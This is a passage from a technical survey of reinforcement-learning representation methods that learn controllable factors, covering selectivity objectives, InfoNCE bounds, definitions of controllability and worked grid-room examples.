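# Learning Controllable Factors as Representations in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

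## Background: how an agent represents what it sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's sensors usually deliver far more data than it needs. A small camera image holds thousands of numbers, but the facts a robot needs to act (where it is, whether a door is open) might fit into five or six. State representation learning means learning a function that turns the image into those few numbers.

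Methods differ mainly in the task they use to train the function that turns observations into a representation. Many train it to reconstruct the image or predict reward. A smaller group trains it to describe the environment by what the agent's actions can change. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), an early work in this group, argued that a learner that can act on its environment may discover causal structure it would miss by only watching.

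### States, observations and the encoder

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In the notation of *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), this consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A (the action space), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent acts by a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ.

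The agent usually receives an observation o, such as an image, rather than the state itself. An encoder φ, in practice a neural network, turns the observation into a short list of numbers h = φ(o) = (h₁, …, h_d). This list is the representation, and each number in it is a feature. A factor is a variable of the environment itself, such as an object's position. A representation can contain all the information about the factors even if no single feature matches any one factor.

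### A room with a lamp, a television and a door

Suppose, for example, that an agent moves around a room laid out as a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Its five actions are stepping up, down, left or right, and pressing a switch that turns a small lamp on or off, which it can do from anywhere in the room. A television runs through a loop of 16 pictures whatever the agent does. A partition divides the room, and its door opens and shuts on a timer and is open half the time. The agent's observation is a greyscale camera picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. The television fills a large part of the picture, while the agent and the lamp take up very little of it.

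If the picture showed the door but not the timer, two identical pictures could be followed by different futures, so a single observation would not determine the state. Agents often handle this kind of missing information by encoding several recent observations together. For simplicity, we assume that a dial above the door shows the timer, so a single picture is enough.

The agent's actions can change its position and the lamp. They cannot change the door, but the door affects what happens when the agent steps towards the doorway. The television does not respond to the agent's actions or affect its movements. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) divides the state of an environment into these three groups, and it matters a good deal which of them a training method preserves.

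### Four training signals

Nobody labels the pictures with the true factors, so the encoder has to learn through a substitute task. Four such tasks are common, and researchers often combine their losses in a weighted sum.

**Reconstructing the observation.** An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder g and trains both to make g(φ(o)) as close as possible to o, typically by minimising the squared error over all pixels. The resulting representation tends to keep objects that fill many pixels and lose small ones. In the room, it keeps the television but may lose the lamp. Echchahed and Castro describe this as a common failure, in which the model preserves distracting detail when the part of the picture that matters for the task is small.

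One way to train an encoder is with a forward model, which predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. *State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) explains that the prediction error flows back through the forward model into the encoder and trains both. The encoder tends to keep what is predictable, including a video looping on a television, and to drop random flicker. But the encoder also produces the prediction target, so if it gives the same numbers for every picture, the predictions are perfect but useless. These methods need a guard against this collapse.

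**Predicting reward.** A representation trained to predict reward keeps what bears on the reward and drops the rest. If the reward comes from reaching a corner beyond the partition, the representation keeps the agent's position and the door but can drop the lamp. An agent that later gets a task involving the lamp must first learn to represent it. Bastankhah and colleagues raise this objection to reward-based features. When rewards are rare, the agent also has little to learn from.

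**Relating observations to actions.** An inverse model takes the representations before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. The position and the lamp reveal the action, but the television doesn't help predict it, so training does little to make the encoder keep the television. It is unclear whether the encoder would keep the door. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) uses a contrastive method to relate observations to actions, and recovers variables that the agent can control independently of one another. It also notes that some variables relevant to a problem may not be controllable.

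### Mutual information and the contrastive loss

Information theory gives "keep" and "drop" exact meanings. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about X, in bits, before anyone observes it. A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, a television that shows 16 pictures equally often has 4 bits, and the position of an agent that is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares has 6 bits.

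Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that a second variable removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. The television's present picture determines the next one, so the two share 4 bits. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to press the lamp's switch. The lamp's present state then carries 0 bits about its next state. If we also know whether the agent pressed the switch, the present state carries the full 1 bit.

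Computing mutual information between images directly is hard. Contrastive learning sets a multiple-choice test instead, and the usual form of the test is InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Take an observation o, its true successor, and N − 1 observations from random other moments. A score f, for instance the exponential of a similarity between two representations, rates how well each of the N candidates fits o. The loss, averaged over many such draws, is

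L = −log₂ [ f(true successor, o) / sum of f(candidate, o) over all N candidates ]

The loss L is small when the true successor receives nearly all of the total score. The best possible score for a candidate is proportional to p(candidate | o) / p(candidate), the same ratio that appears in the formula for mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues derived the bound I ≥ log₂ N − L, where I is the mutual information and N is the number of candidates. A collapsed encoder scores every candidate equally, so its loss stays at log₂ N.

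For example, let N = 2, and let the score use only the door. The dial in the present picture determines whether the door will be open at the next step. Half the time, the random candidate shows the door in the same position as the true successor does, so the scores tie and the loss is 1 bit. The rest of the time, the door's position identifies the true successor and the loss is 0. Even a perfect score therefore has an average loss of ½ bit, so the bound is 1 − ½ = ½ bit, while the true mutual information is 1 bit.

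With eight candidates the same calculation gives:

| The score uses only | Information shared by present and next step | Best loss (chance = 3 bits) | Bound log₂ 8 − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp, action unknown | 0 bits | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| the door | 1 bit | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| the television | 4 bits | 0.41 | 2.59 |

So an encoder trained with InfoNCE, without access to the agent's actions, reduces its loss most by tracking the television and not at all by tracking the one object in the room that the agent can switch. Any fix has to include the action in the contrastive task.

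The InfoNCE bound is a poor measure of mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that the bound can never exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with eight candidates it cannot exceed 3 bits, even if the true value is 6. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE targets a different quantity from mutual information, and that the scores it learns are right only up to an unknown factor that can vary with the context. They also corrected the loss so that it estimated mutual information well, but found that the corrected version gave no better features for later tasks. InfoNCE's usefulness for learning features evidently does not depend on measuring mutual information accurately.

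### Why an autoencoder can leave x and y mixed

Suppose an autoencoder has learned to represent the agent's position in the room with two features, x and y. Replacing them with u = x + y and v = x − y would leave the reconstruction error unchanged, because the decoder can recover x as (u + v)/2 and y as (u − v)/2 and draw the same picture. But when the agent steps right, from (3, 5) to (4, 5), both new features change, u from 8 to 9 and v from −2 to −1, whereas only x changed before.

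*Independently Controllable Factors* gives the general argument. For any invertible transformation T, replacing the encoder φ with T∘φ and the decoder g with g∘T⁻¹ leaves every output of the autoencoder unchanged, because g(T⁻¹(T(φ(o)))) = g(φ(o)). The training loss therefore cannot favour a representation that separates the factors over one that mixes them. The paper also reports a small experiment in which the agent was a 2-by-2-pixel square that could move in four directions on a 12-by-12 grid. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the square correctly but did not represent its x and y positions in separate features. A second autoencoder, trained both to reconstruct the image and to let separate policies change separate features, represented the two positions separately.

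The damage is easy to overlook because testing what the representation as a whole contains will not reveal the mixing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works through the linear case, in which the decoder is a matrix W with orthonormal columns and the remixing is a rotation Q. Since (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, W and WQ reconstruct every input identically. A linear readout with access to all the features also does equally well on either version, though any one feature may have lost its predictive power.

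*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of independent factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new feature depends on every factor but the joint distribution stays the same. Requiring features to be statistically independent therefore cannot single out the true factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. Some mixtures are harder for a network to learn than others, so the researchers also tested whether training favours separated features in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets. Random seeds and tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-separated models without the true labels.

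Predicting the future does not remove the problem either. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that pulls the representations of successive observations together while holding their overall distribution to a Gaussian, which prevents collapse. If the true factors are independent and Gaussian, and drift linearly from step to step, the method recovers them up to a rotation. This strong guarantee still allows the method to learn u and v instead of x and y, because u and v are, apart from their scale, a rotation and reflection of x and y.

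How much this matters depends on how the features are used. Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning in the rotated features yields the same plan at the same cost, provided the cost does not depend on the rotation. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that better-separated features reduce the data needed for later tasks. Blended features become a problem when a system has to act through one feature at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left while keeping a nearby knife still. If one feature blends the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

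Separating the factors requires extra information, which can come from the observations or from the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues proved that a rotation can be undone if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. In the room, this would help distinguish the lamp from the television, because they light up different pixels. It would not help distinguish x from y, because each can alter any pixel of the floor. The agent's actions do distinguish them, since a step to the right changes x but not y.

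## What counts as controllable

To train an encoder to represent what the agent's actions change, researchers have to define what it means for an action to change a factor. Their definitions identify the same factors in a static environment where actions take effect immediately, but differ when the background moves by itself or an effect is delayed.

### Three groups of factors

Bastankhah and colleagues write their three groups as s = (y, w, e), and assume that the transition probabilities factorise:

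p(s′ | s, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e)

The action a appears only in the first term, so y is the controllable part of the state. The agent can't influence w or e, but w also appears in the first term because it changes how the agent's actions affect y. The factors in y and w are control-relevant, and those in e are control-irrelevant.

In the room, y consists of the agent's position and the lamp, w of the door and its timer, and e of the television. If the television switched to a cartoon whenever the door opened, the last term would become p(e′ | e, w). Bastankhah and colleagues extend their results to this case under a mild extra assumption. The television would still be control-irrelevant because it would not influence y.

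The earlier *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) defines the same three groups using a causal graph, with arrows from each variable, and from the action, to whatever it directly affects at the next step. Every variable downstream of the action is controllable. Any other variable upstream of a controllable one is "action-relevant", and the rest are irrelevant. In the paper's example, two doors that a robot can open are controllable, an obstacle that may block one of them is action-relevant, and a clock on the wall is irrelevant.

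Other papers use only two groups, and they put a timed door in different ones. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) separates what the agent's actions can affect from what they cannot, so the door would be grouped with the television. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) looks for the smallest set of factors s for which the dynamics split into p(s′ | s, a) · p(e′ | e). The door has to be in s, because the agent's next position depends on it. The paper notes that its "control-endogenous" state includes many factors that are not controllable. A proof that a method recovers this state applies to y and w together.

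### Changing one factor and leaving the rest

An agent may be able to change a factor only by also changing others. *Independently Controllable Factors* calls a factor independently controllable if some policy changes that factor and no other. Its training objective measures change by how much each feature's value differs between consecutive observations.

*From Pixels to Factors* measures change against a baseline. The agent has a special action a₀, which does nothing, and what follows a₀ is the environment's natural behaviour. Let Ψ(s, a) be the set of factors that action a affects in state s. The paper assumes that

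T(s′ | s, a) = [ product of T(s′ᵢ | s, a) over the factors i in Ψ(s, a) ] × [ product of T(s′ⱼ | s, a₀) over all other factors j ]

where T is the transition probability. Factors outside Ψ(s, a) behave as they would have if the agent had done nothing. For each independently controllable factor, there must be some state and action after which its next value has a clearly different distribution from the one that follows a₀. The paper's illustration is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp may occasionally flicker on or change colour by itself, but comparing a flipped switch with an untouched one still reveals which property the switch governs.

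The two definitions agree when nothing changes unless the agent acts, but they can disagree in the room, where some things change on their own. Suppose the agent can also wait, and the timer has been stopped so that only the television changes on its own. When the agent presses the switch, the lamp changes and the television also shows a new picture. If "modifies" means any change between observations, the lamp doesn't count as controllable, because no policy modifies it alone, while the television does, because waiting changes only the television. Comparing against a no-action baseline classifies both correctly, because the picture would have changed without the agent's action and the lamp would not have.

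Comparing with the baseline also detects actions that prevent a change. Pressing pause leaves the television's picture unchanged, so the effect is visible only in comparison with the picture that would have come next. *From Pixels to Factors* lists a static world among the assumptions it drops from earlier work. It is therefore safer to define an independently controllable factor as one that the agent can change while leaving the others as they would otherwise have been.

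This definition needs a clear idea of doing nothing, which philosophers of action have disagreed about. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) describes von Wright's account, in which an agent produces an outcome if acting ensures it and not acting ensures its absence. It also mentions a rival account by Belnap and colleagues, in which refraining from an action always means performing another one. The room's agent fits the rival account because it originally had five actions, none of which was waiting. Walking into a wall would serve as a makeshift a₀, but only when the agent is next to a wall.

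Even where an agent can wait, waiting can have consequences. *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) describes an agent next to a bomb that loses health if it stands still or moves left, but not if it moves right. If standing still is the baseline, the agent gets no blame for the health it loses by standing still. If the agent is instead held responsible whenever another action would have led to a different result, an agent idling beside a box gets credit for the box staying where it is, because it could have pushed it. The paper proposes comparing each action's effect with the average effect over all actions. Suppose the blast takes away one point of health. With three equally likely actions, the average loss is ⅔ of a point, so standing still is responsible for an extra ⅓. If we add a fourth action that also escapes the blast, the average loss falls to ½ and the share due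 to standing still rises to ½, although the bomb is the same.

These objections are about assigning responsibility for a single event. They do not affect whether a factor such as health is controllable at all, because whether all actions have the same effect on it does not depend on which action is the baseline. But the baseline does affect which actions count as changing which factors, and so which factors look independent. For example, moving left changes only the agent's position when compared with standing still, but changes both position and health when compared with moving right.

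### One step or many

A cart on a rail has position p and velocity v. At each step the agent applies a push a, and the state becomes p′ = p + v and v′ = v + a. The push changes the next velocity, but the next position is p + v whatever the agent does. The push affects the position only one step later. So only the velocity is controllable in one step, but both are controllable in two.

*From Pixels to Factors* assumes that an action's effect is visible immediately and leaves delayed effects to future work. Wang and colleagues count effects that appear after any number of steps. The y, w, e factorisation implicitly covers delayed effects too, because y has to include the cart's position as well as its velocity.

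Delays can be much harder to spot than this. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) give an example with four states in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. At one state, the junction, the agent can choose between a loop of three steps and a loop of two. In the other three states, both actions do the same thing. Call the last state before the junction on the long loop C, and the only other state on the short loop D. The agent can reach D one step after leaving the junction and C after two, but its choices can't decide between C and D until four steps after the junction. By then, taking the short loop and starting the long one leads to C, while taking the long loop and starting the short one leads to D. A method that looked at most three steps ahead could miss that the agent has this control, even though the agent can get from any state to any other within three steps.

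Control engineers use "controllable" for whole systems. *Sparsity in Partially Controllable Linear Systems* (Efroni, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition for a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + noise, where x is the state and u is the input. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it, on average, to any state. This is possible exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …] has full rank, meaning as many independent columns as the state has variables. For the cart, with the state written as (p, v), B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has full rank, and two pushes can give the cart any position and velocity.

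The engineering test is stricter than the one for factors. An agent that can knock a vase off a table controls whether the vase is broken, in the sense that the agent's actions affect the vase's future, but the vase fails the engineering test because the agent cannot restore it. The room as a whole also fails, however well the agent can work the lamp, because no action changes the television.

Efroni and colleagues study systems that fail the test, and divide them into linear counterparts of y, w and e. In their example of a wind farm, the turbines' orientation is controllable, the wind that reaches them is uncontrollable but relevant, and some distant wind readings are irrelevant because mountains or valleys separate them from the turbines. They prove that, for a standard quadratic cost, the best controller can ignore the irrelevant block. In general it cannot ignore the uncontrollable but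 relevant block, and they give an example with a single controllable variable in which the best policy depends on how every uncontrollable variable evolves.

### Hard cases

The television in the room belongs to e only because the agent has no remote control. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a noisy television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) placed a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Whether such a button gives the agent control depends on what the television would otherwise do. Suppose there are 16 possible pictures and the agent can wait or press a button:

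| Television and remote | Does the next picture's distribution depend on the action? | Most information the choice of action can carry to the next picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop; one button for each picture | yes | 4 bits |
| Fixed loop; one button that jumps to a random picture | yes | 0.83 bits |
| Random picture at every step; one button that draws another random picture | no | 0 bits |

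Under the factorisation, the television in the second row belongs to y, although the agent cannot choose which picture it gets. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) has a similar case, in which a "watch TV" action moves the agent at random to one of two states. The agent decides whether to take the action, but not which state follows. Bastankhah and colleagues treat behaviours as distinct only if they reliably lead to different outcomes, so a method built on their criterion would score the 16-button remote far higher than the random one. In the third row, the button has an effect, since it draws a new picture, but it gives the agent no control.

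*From Pixels to Factors* tests its method on a taxi game in which the passenger moves only when riding in the taxi. The passenger's position is controllable, but not independently controllable in one step, because each step that moves the passenger also moves the taxi. Over many steps it is independently controllable, because the taxi can pick up the passenger, drop them somewhere else and drive back to where it started, so that only the passenger's position has changed.

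The agent's shadow counts as controllable because its future depends on the agent's actions, but under a fixed light no policy of any length can move the shadow and leave the agent's position unchanged. It is better to treat the shadow as a second measurement of the agent's position than as a separate factor. Wang and colleagues assume that the state has no redundant variables of this kind, and give the example of a state that lists both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand. If the light drifts across the ceiling by itself, it affects where the shadow falls after the agent takes a step. The light's position is therefore control-relevant if the shadow is included as a factor, but can be irrelevant otherwise.

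The time horizon also matters. Suppose the agent has just picked up a key, and the locked door it opens is 50 steps away. No single action can open the door from here, but a long enough sequence can. Methods that look further ahead usually consider either the state exactly n steps later or the state a random number of steps later, where k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. The chance of drawing 50 or more steps is γ⁴⁹, which is 0.6% for γ = 0.9 and 61% for γ = 0.99. The door is controllable in both cases, but with γ = 0.9 it would hardly affect training.

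Bastankhah and colleagues describe an agent standing beside a door that is locked or open by chance. The agent reaches both situations by the same actions, but it has more control over its future when the door is open. Without a key, the lock would belong to w, the factors the agent can't control. If the agent gets a key that works, the lock moves to y, the factors it can control.

### By which actions, and how soon

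Whether a factor is controllable depends on the available actions and the time horizon as well as on the factor itself. A factor is controllable by an action set A within n steps if, from some state, two policies that use only actions in A give the factor different distributions at some moment in the next n steps.

Under this definition, adding actions or allowing more steps can never make a controllable factor uncontrollable, because the two policies that showed the difference are still available. If the room's agent gets a remote, the television moves from e to y. A new action can also change the status of factors it does not affect. If the remote works only while the mains power is on, the power supply moves from e to w. Taking away the lamp's switch moves the lamp from y to e, provided none of the agent's other actions depend on the light.

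Researchers can change what counts as controllable when they design experiments. In the house simulator used in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, an agent can normally choose between three camera elevations. The researchers instead changed the elevation at random and counted it as information the encoder should discard. *From Pixels to Factors* compares two grid worlds. In one, the agent moves up, down, left and right, and two factors are enough. In the other, it can also rotate, and its moves depend on which way it faces, so the representation needs a third factor for orientation.

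Even when the actions and the horizon are fixed, there can be more than one valid choice of factors. Levine and colleagues show that one environment can have two different splits into controllable and uncontrollable parts, both equally small. In a version of their example, suppose a bulb beside the lamp in the room blinks on and off at alternate steps, whatever the agent does. One description of the room uses the lamp and the bulb. Another uses the bulb and whether the lamp matches it. In the second description, waiting flips the match at every step and pressing the switch preserves it, so the match responds to the agent's actions as predictably as the lamp does. The bulb is the uncontrollable part in both descriptions. An encoder that learned "match" instead of "lamp" would have found a controllable variable, but would still score badly against a list of factors that included only the lamp.

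## Features paired with policies: the selectivity objective

If an agent knew which factors it controlled, it could practise changing them one at a time, but it starts with only images. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proposed jointly learning K features and K policies, where policy k should change feature k and no other. Much the same group extended the idea a few months later in *Independently Controllable Factors*, and again in 2018.

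### Each feature's share of the change

Suppose action a takes the agent from observation o to o′, and its features change from h to h′. The selectivity of feature k is

sel(o, a, k) = E[ |h′ₖ − hₖ| / Σⱼ |h′ⱼ − hⱼ| ]

where the sum runs over all K features and E averages over the action's possible outcomes. Selectivity is feature k's share of the total change, so it is 1 when only feature k changes and 0 when feature k stays the same. If the agent walks into a wall and nothing changes, the share is 0/0, and the programmer has to decide what to do with it.

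Unlike reconstruction error, selectivity distinguishes separate x and y features from a rotated mixture of them. In the table, policy 1 steps right and policy 2 steps up:

| Features | Size of changes after a step right | Score of feature 1 | Size of changes after a step up | Score of feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| rotated by 10 degrees | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.85 | (0.17, 0.98) | 0.85 | 1.70 |
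| rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 1 |

For any single action the shares add up to 1, but each feature has its own policy, so the total can be as high as K. The total reaches K only if each feature has an action that changes only that feature. Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't change the scores, but multiplying just one of the 45-degree features by ten raises its share and lowers the other's by the same amount. The result depends on the moves running along x and y, since diagonal moves would favour the 45-degree features.

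Lesort and colleagues describe a related loss from robotics in which the i-th feature should accelerate in line with the i-th component of the action. That loss fixes the pairing in advance, whereas with selectivity the agent learns which policy goes with which factor during training.

### Training the features and policies together

Some factors are not controllable, so the researchers combined selectivity with reconstruction, which was meant to capture the main factors of the picture whether or not the agent controls them. With encoder φ and decoder g, the loss is

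L = E[ ½‖o − g(φ(o))‖² ] − λ Σₖ E[ Σₐ πₖ(a | o) sel(o, a, k) ]

where λ sets the weight of selectivity against reconstruction. All three rows of the table allow equally good reconstruction, so in principle any positive λ is enough to favour the first.

*Independently Controllable Factors* gives this training loop:

1. Take an observation from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error.
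3. For each k, sample actions from policy k and measure the selectivity of feature k. Adjust the encoder to raise it.
4. Adjust policy k to make the more selective actions more likely, then start again.

The encoder can learn by backpropagation. The policies learn by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with selectivity as the reward. REINFORCE raises the probability of an action in proportion to how far its selectivity exceeds a baseline, such as the average selectivity.

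Neither the feature nor its policy has to be right at the start. If feature 1 responds a little more to steps right than to other moves, policy 1 will start to choose steps right more often, and the encoder is then trained more on making feature 1 respond to them. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a small test with eight actions, some of which changed a square's colour. Each policy quickly settled on one action, and the encoder learned to make the matching feature respond to it.

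The formula above gives equal credit for raising and lowering a feature, so a policy that steps left and right at random scores as well as one that always steps right. "Directed" selectivity drops the absolute value from the numerator, so the policy has to increase its feature. This is useful when raising and lowering a factor require different behaviour.

### A square and two digits

The main test, with the small square described earlier, used four features and directed selectivity. Two features came to track the square's x position, one rising and the other falling as the square moved right, and the other two tracked its y position in the same way. The four policies moved the square left, right, up and down.

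Two features would have been enough for two coordinates. When the square steps right, features equal to x and −x change by the same amount, so neither can have a selectivity above 0.5. Two such pairs, one for each coordinate, have a total selectivity of at most 2, the same as one x feature, one y feature and two that never change. But Bengio and colleagues used log(1 + sel) for directed selectivity, which gives a higher total when the same selectivity is spread evenly over more features. The two pairs score 4 ln 1.5 = 1.62, compared with 2 ln 2 = 1.39 when two features never change. Two identical copies of x would score the same as x and −x, so the formula does not explain why the learned features had opposite signs.

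*Independently Controllable Factors* repeated the test with unreliable actions. With probability p, the square either stayed still or made a random move. Training still recovered both coordinates with p as high as 0.5, though it needed a smaller learning rate. This is not very surprising, because even if random moves replace half of all moves, the square still moves horizontally three times out of four when the action is "right". Under the undirected formula, an x feature would score 0.75 on average, while a 45-degree feature would still score only 0.5.

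Another test trained the encoder without reconstruction. The picture showed two handwritten digits, and the agent had eight actions, which moved either digit in one of four directions. Each of the digits' four coordinates had at least one feature that tracked it almost linearly. Training was slower than with an autoencoder, but the encoder could learn from the actions alone. A feature that never changes has a selectivity of 0, which discourages the collapse that can occur in forward models.

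These results are encouraging, but they come from very easy environments in which everything that moved was under the agent's control. The evidence is mainly plots, with no numerical score for how well the features matched the coordinates.

### When something else is moving

*Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its method cannot account for background dynamics or the influence of other agents. Its simpler setups assume a fixed set of objects that do not move on their own.

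In the room with the television, a feature that tracks the television lowers the total selectivity. Suppose three features track x, y and the lamp, and each has an action that changes it alone, so the total is 3. Now add a fourth feature that tracks the television and changes by 1 at every step, the same amount that an action changes each of the others. Each of the first three features then accounts for only half of the change its policy makes, and scores 0.5. The television feature scores 0.5 when the agent's action changes another feature, and 1 when the agent walks into a wall and no other feature changes. The total is therefore at most 2.5, so the encoder would score higher by keeping the fourth feature constant. The reconstruction objective, however, favours tracking the television, because it fills so much of the picture.

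*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018) tested selectivity with an agent that moved a 3-by-3 square around a 24-by-24 picture while one or more obstacles moved at random. Sawada used a logarithmic version of selectivity and chose λ to keep as many objects in the reconstruction as possible without mixing the controllable factors. The obstacles still disappeared from the reconstruction, although a plain autoencoder reproduced them. Each of the four features had its own policy, so none was free to represent an obstacle.

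The features for the square still correlated strongly with their matching coordinates, with absolute values between 0.84 and 0.89 with one obstacle and about 0.97 with several. Their correlations with the other coordinate never exceeded 0.13. So the method can find what the agent controls against a moving background, at least when the moving objects are small.

But losing the obstacles mattered for control, even though the agent could not control them, because hitting one sent the square back to its starting point. Sawada added a second encoder and decoder for the obstacles and summed the two decoders' output images. When the two networks were trained together from scratch, they confused the square with the obstacles. Sawada solved this by training the selectivity network on its own first. An agent using both sets of features then reached a goal in fewer steps than one using only the selectivity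 features.

### From numbered factors to codes

Numbering the factors from 1 to K works only if the set of factors is small and fixed. A household robot may encounter thousands of kinds of object, but only a few in any one room. *Independently Controllable Factors* therefore replaces the number k with a real-valued vector c, called a factor embedding. A network generates the embedding from the current representation h and random noise, so the available embeddings can depend on what is in the scene. A single policy network takes the embedding as an input and is trained to produce the change that the embedding represents.

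A match score M(h′ − h, c) measures how well the actual change fits the code, and selectivity becomes

sel(h, c) = E[ M(h′ − h, c) / average of |M(h′ − h, c′)| over other sampled codes c′ ]

If each code has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, and M is the size of the change in feature k, this is the original formula multiplied by K. Most of the experiments instead used M = exp(−‖h′ − h − c‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when the change equals the code and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. At each training step the network drew 64 codes, the agent acted on one of them, and the program compared the resulting change with all 64.

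Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, took the logarithm of the ratio:

S(h, c) = E[ log ( M(h′ − h, c) / average of M(h′ − h, c′) ) ]

They proved that the average of S is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the next representation, given the current one. For example, suppose there are four equally likely codes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the policy always produces exactly the change its code describes. With σ = 0.5, M is 1 for the matching code, 0.018 for each of the two perpendicular codes and 0.0003 for the opposite code. The average of these four values is 0.259, so the ratio is 3.86 and its base-2 logarithm is 1.95 bits. The true mutual information is 2 bits, because the change identifies the code. This is close to the multiple-choice test in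 InfoNCE, with codes as the candidates instead of observations.

Unlike the numbered version, the new objective scores x and y the same as the 45-degree mixture unless the network restricts the codes in some way. The exponential match score depends only on the distance between the change and the code, so rotating the features and the codes together doesn't change it. The same is true of the alternative score in the 2018 paper, which is based on the inner product of the change and the code.

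One such restriction may have favoured the mixture. *Independently Controllable Factors* explains that its code network limits each number to between −1 and 1, which places the learned changes at the corners of a hypercube. With two features, the corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the four moves occupy those corners, as they seem to have in a test on MazeBase, a set of small games, every move changes both features equally. The x and y directions are still perpendicular, so both coordinates are easy to read from the two features together, but neither feature alone matches a coordinate.

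The logarithmic objective also rewards distinctive changes, whether they involve one factor or several. Over several steps, "turn on the lamp and move right" can be as easy to recognise as "move right".

### Longer policies and unstable training

The policies in the 2017 MazeBase experiments lasted one step. Thomas and colleagues later trained policies that lasted three steps, and added a forward model that predicted the final representation from the starting representation and the code. They computed the model's error only on the features, not on the pixels, but a decoder could still turn its predictions into recognisable pictures. In a five-step example, one code appeared to mean "go down two squares and keep toggling the switch". When a random action moved the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back.

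But training was unreliable. The code network often produced only some of the possible changes, and policies that should have stayed varied tended to settle on one action. The method also had many settings to tune. Thomas and colleagues called their algorithm "unstable" and suggested that its independence requirement might be too strict.

*From Pixels to Factors* later judged that this work had "limited success in fully aligning" a learned representation of a two-dimensional grid with the true one. That paper's own contrastive method scored 0.996 out of 1 on such a grid. It did not run the selectivity method as a baseline, so its judgment rests on the earlier results. The judgment is fair for the 2018 version, whose objective allows rotations. The evidence for the numbered version is more favourable, although the lowest correlation Sawada found, 0.84, means that a straight line explains only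 about 70% of the variation.

*From Pixels to Factors* also counts determinism among the earlier method's assumptions, although the method still worked when the square's moves were unreliable.

### Which object does a feature describe?

Codes were also meant to help with scenes whose objects vary. If a room always contains one red circle and one green rectangle, feature 3 can always stand for the circle's horizontal position. If the next room contains two circles, it is unclear which circle feature 3 should describe or policy 3 should move. The two-digit experiment avoided this difficulty by making one digit always odd and the other always even.

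Bengio and colleagues connected this to the binding problem in cognitive science, the question of how a system represents which properties belong to which object. Separate detectors for red, blue, circles and squares would respond the same way to a red circle and a blue square as to a red square and a blue circle. An agent with only these detectors could not learn a policy for moving the red circle in particular.

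A code that depends on the scene could act as a temporary name for one object's property, such as "the light in this room". *Independently Controllable Factors* proposes this as an attempt at the problem but acknowledges that a fundamental difficulty remains. Its reported experiments did not test the idea on scenes with changing sets of similar objects.

### Policies for factors that are already known

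Some later researchers kept the idea of one behaviour per factor but stopped learning the factors at the same time. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, start from a given list of factors, such as a car's speed, steering and headlights. The policy receives a code with one component zᵢ for each factor sᵢ, and training maximises

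Σᵢ [ I(sᵢ; zᵢ) − λ I(all other factors; zᵢ) ]

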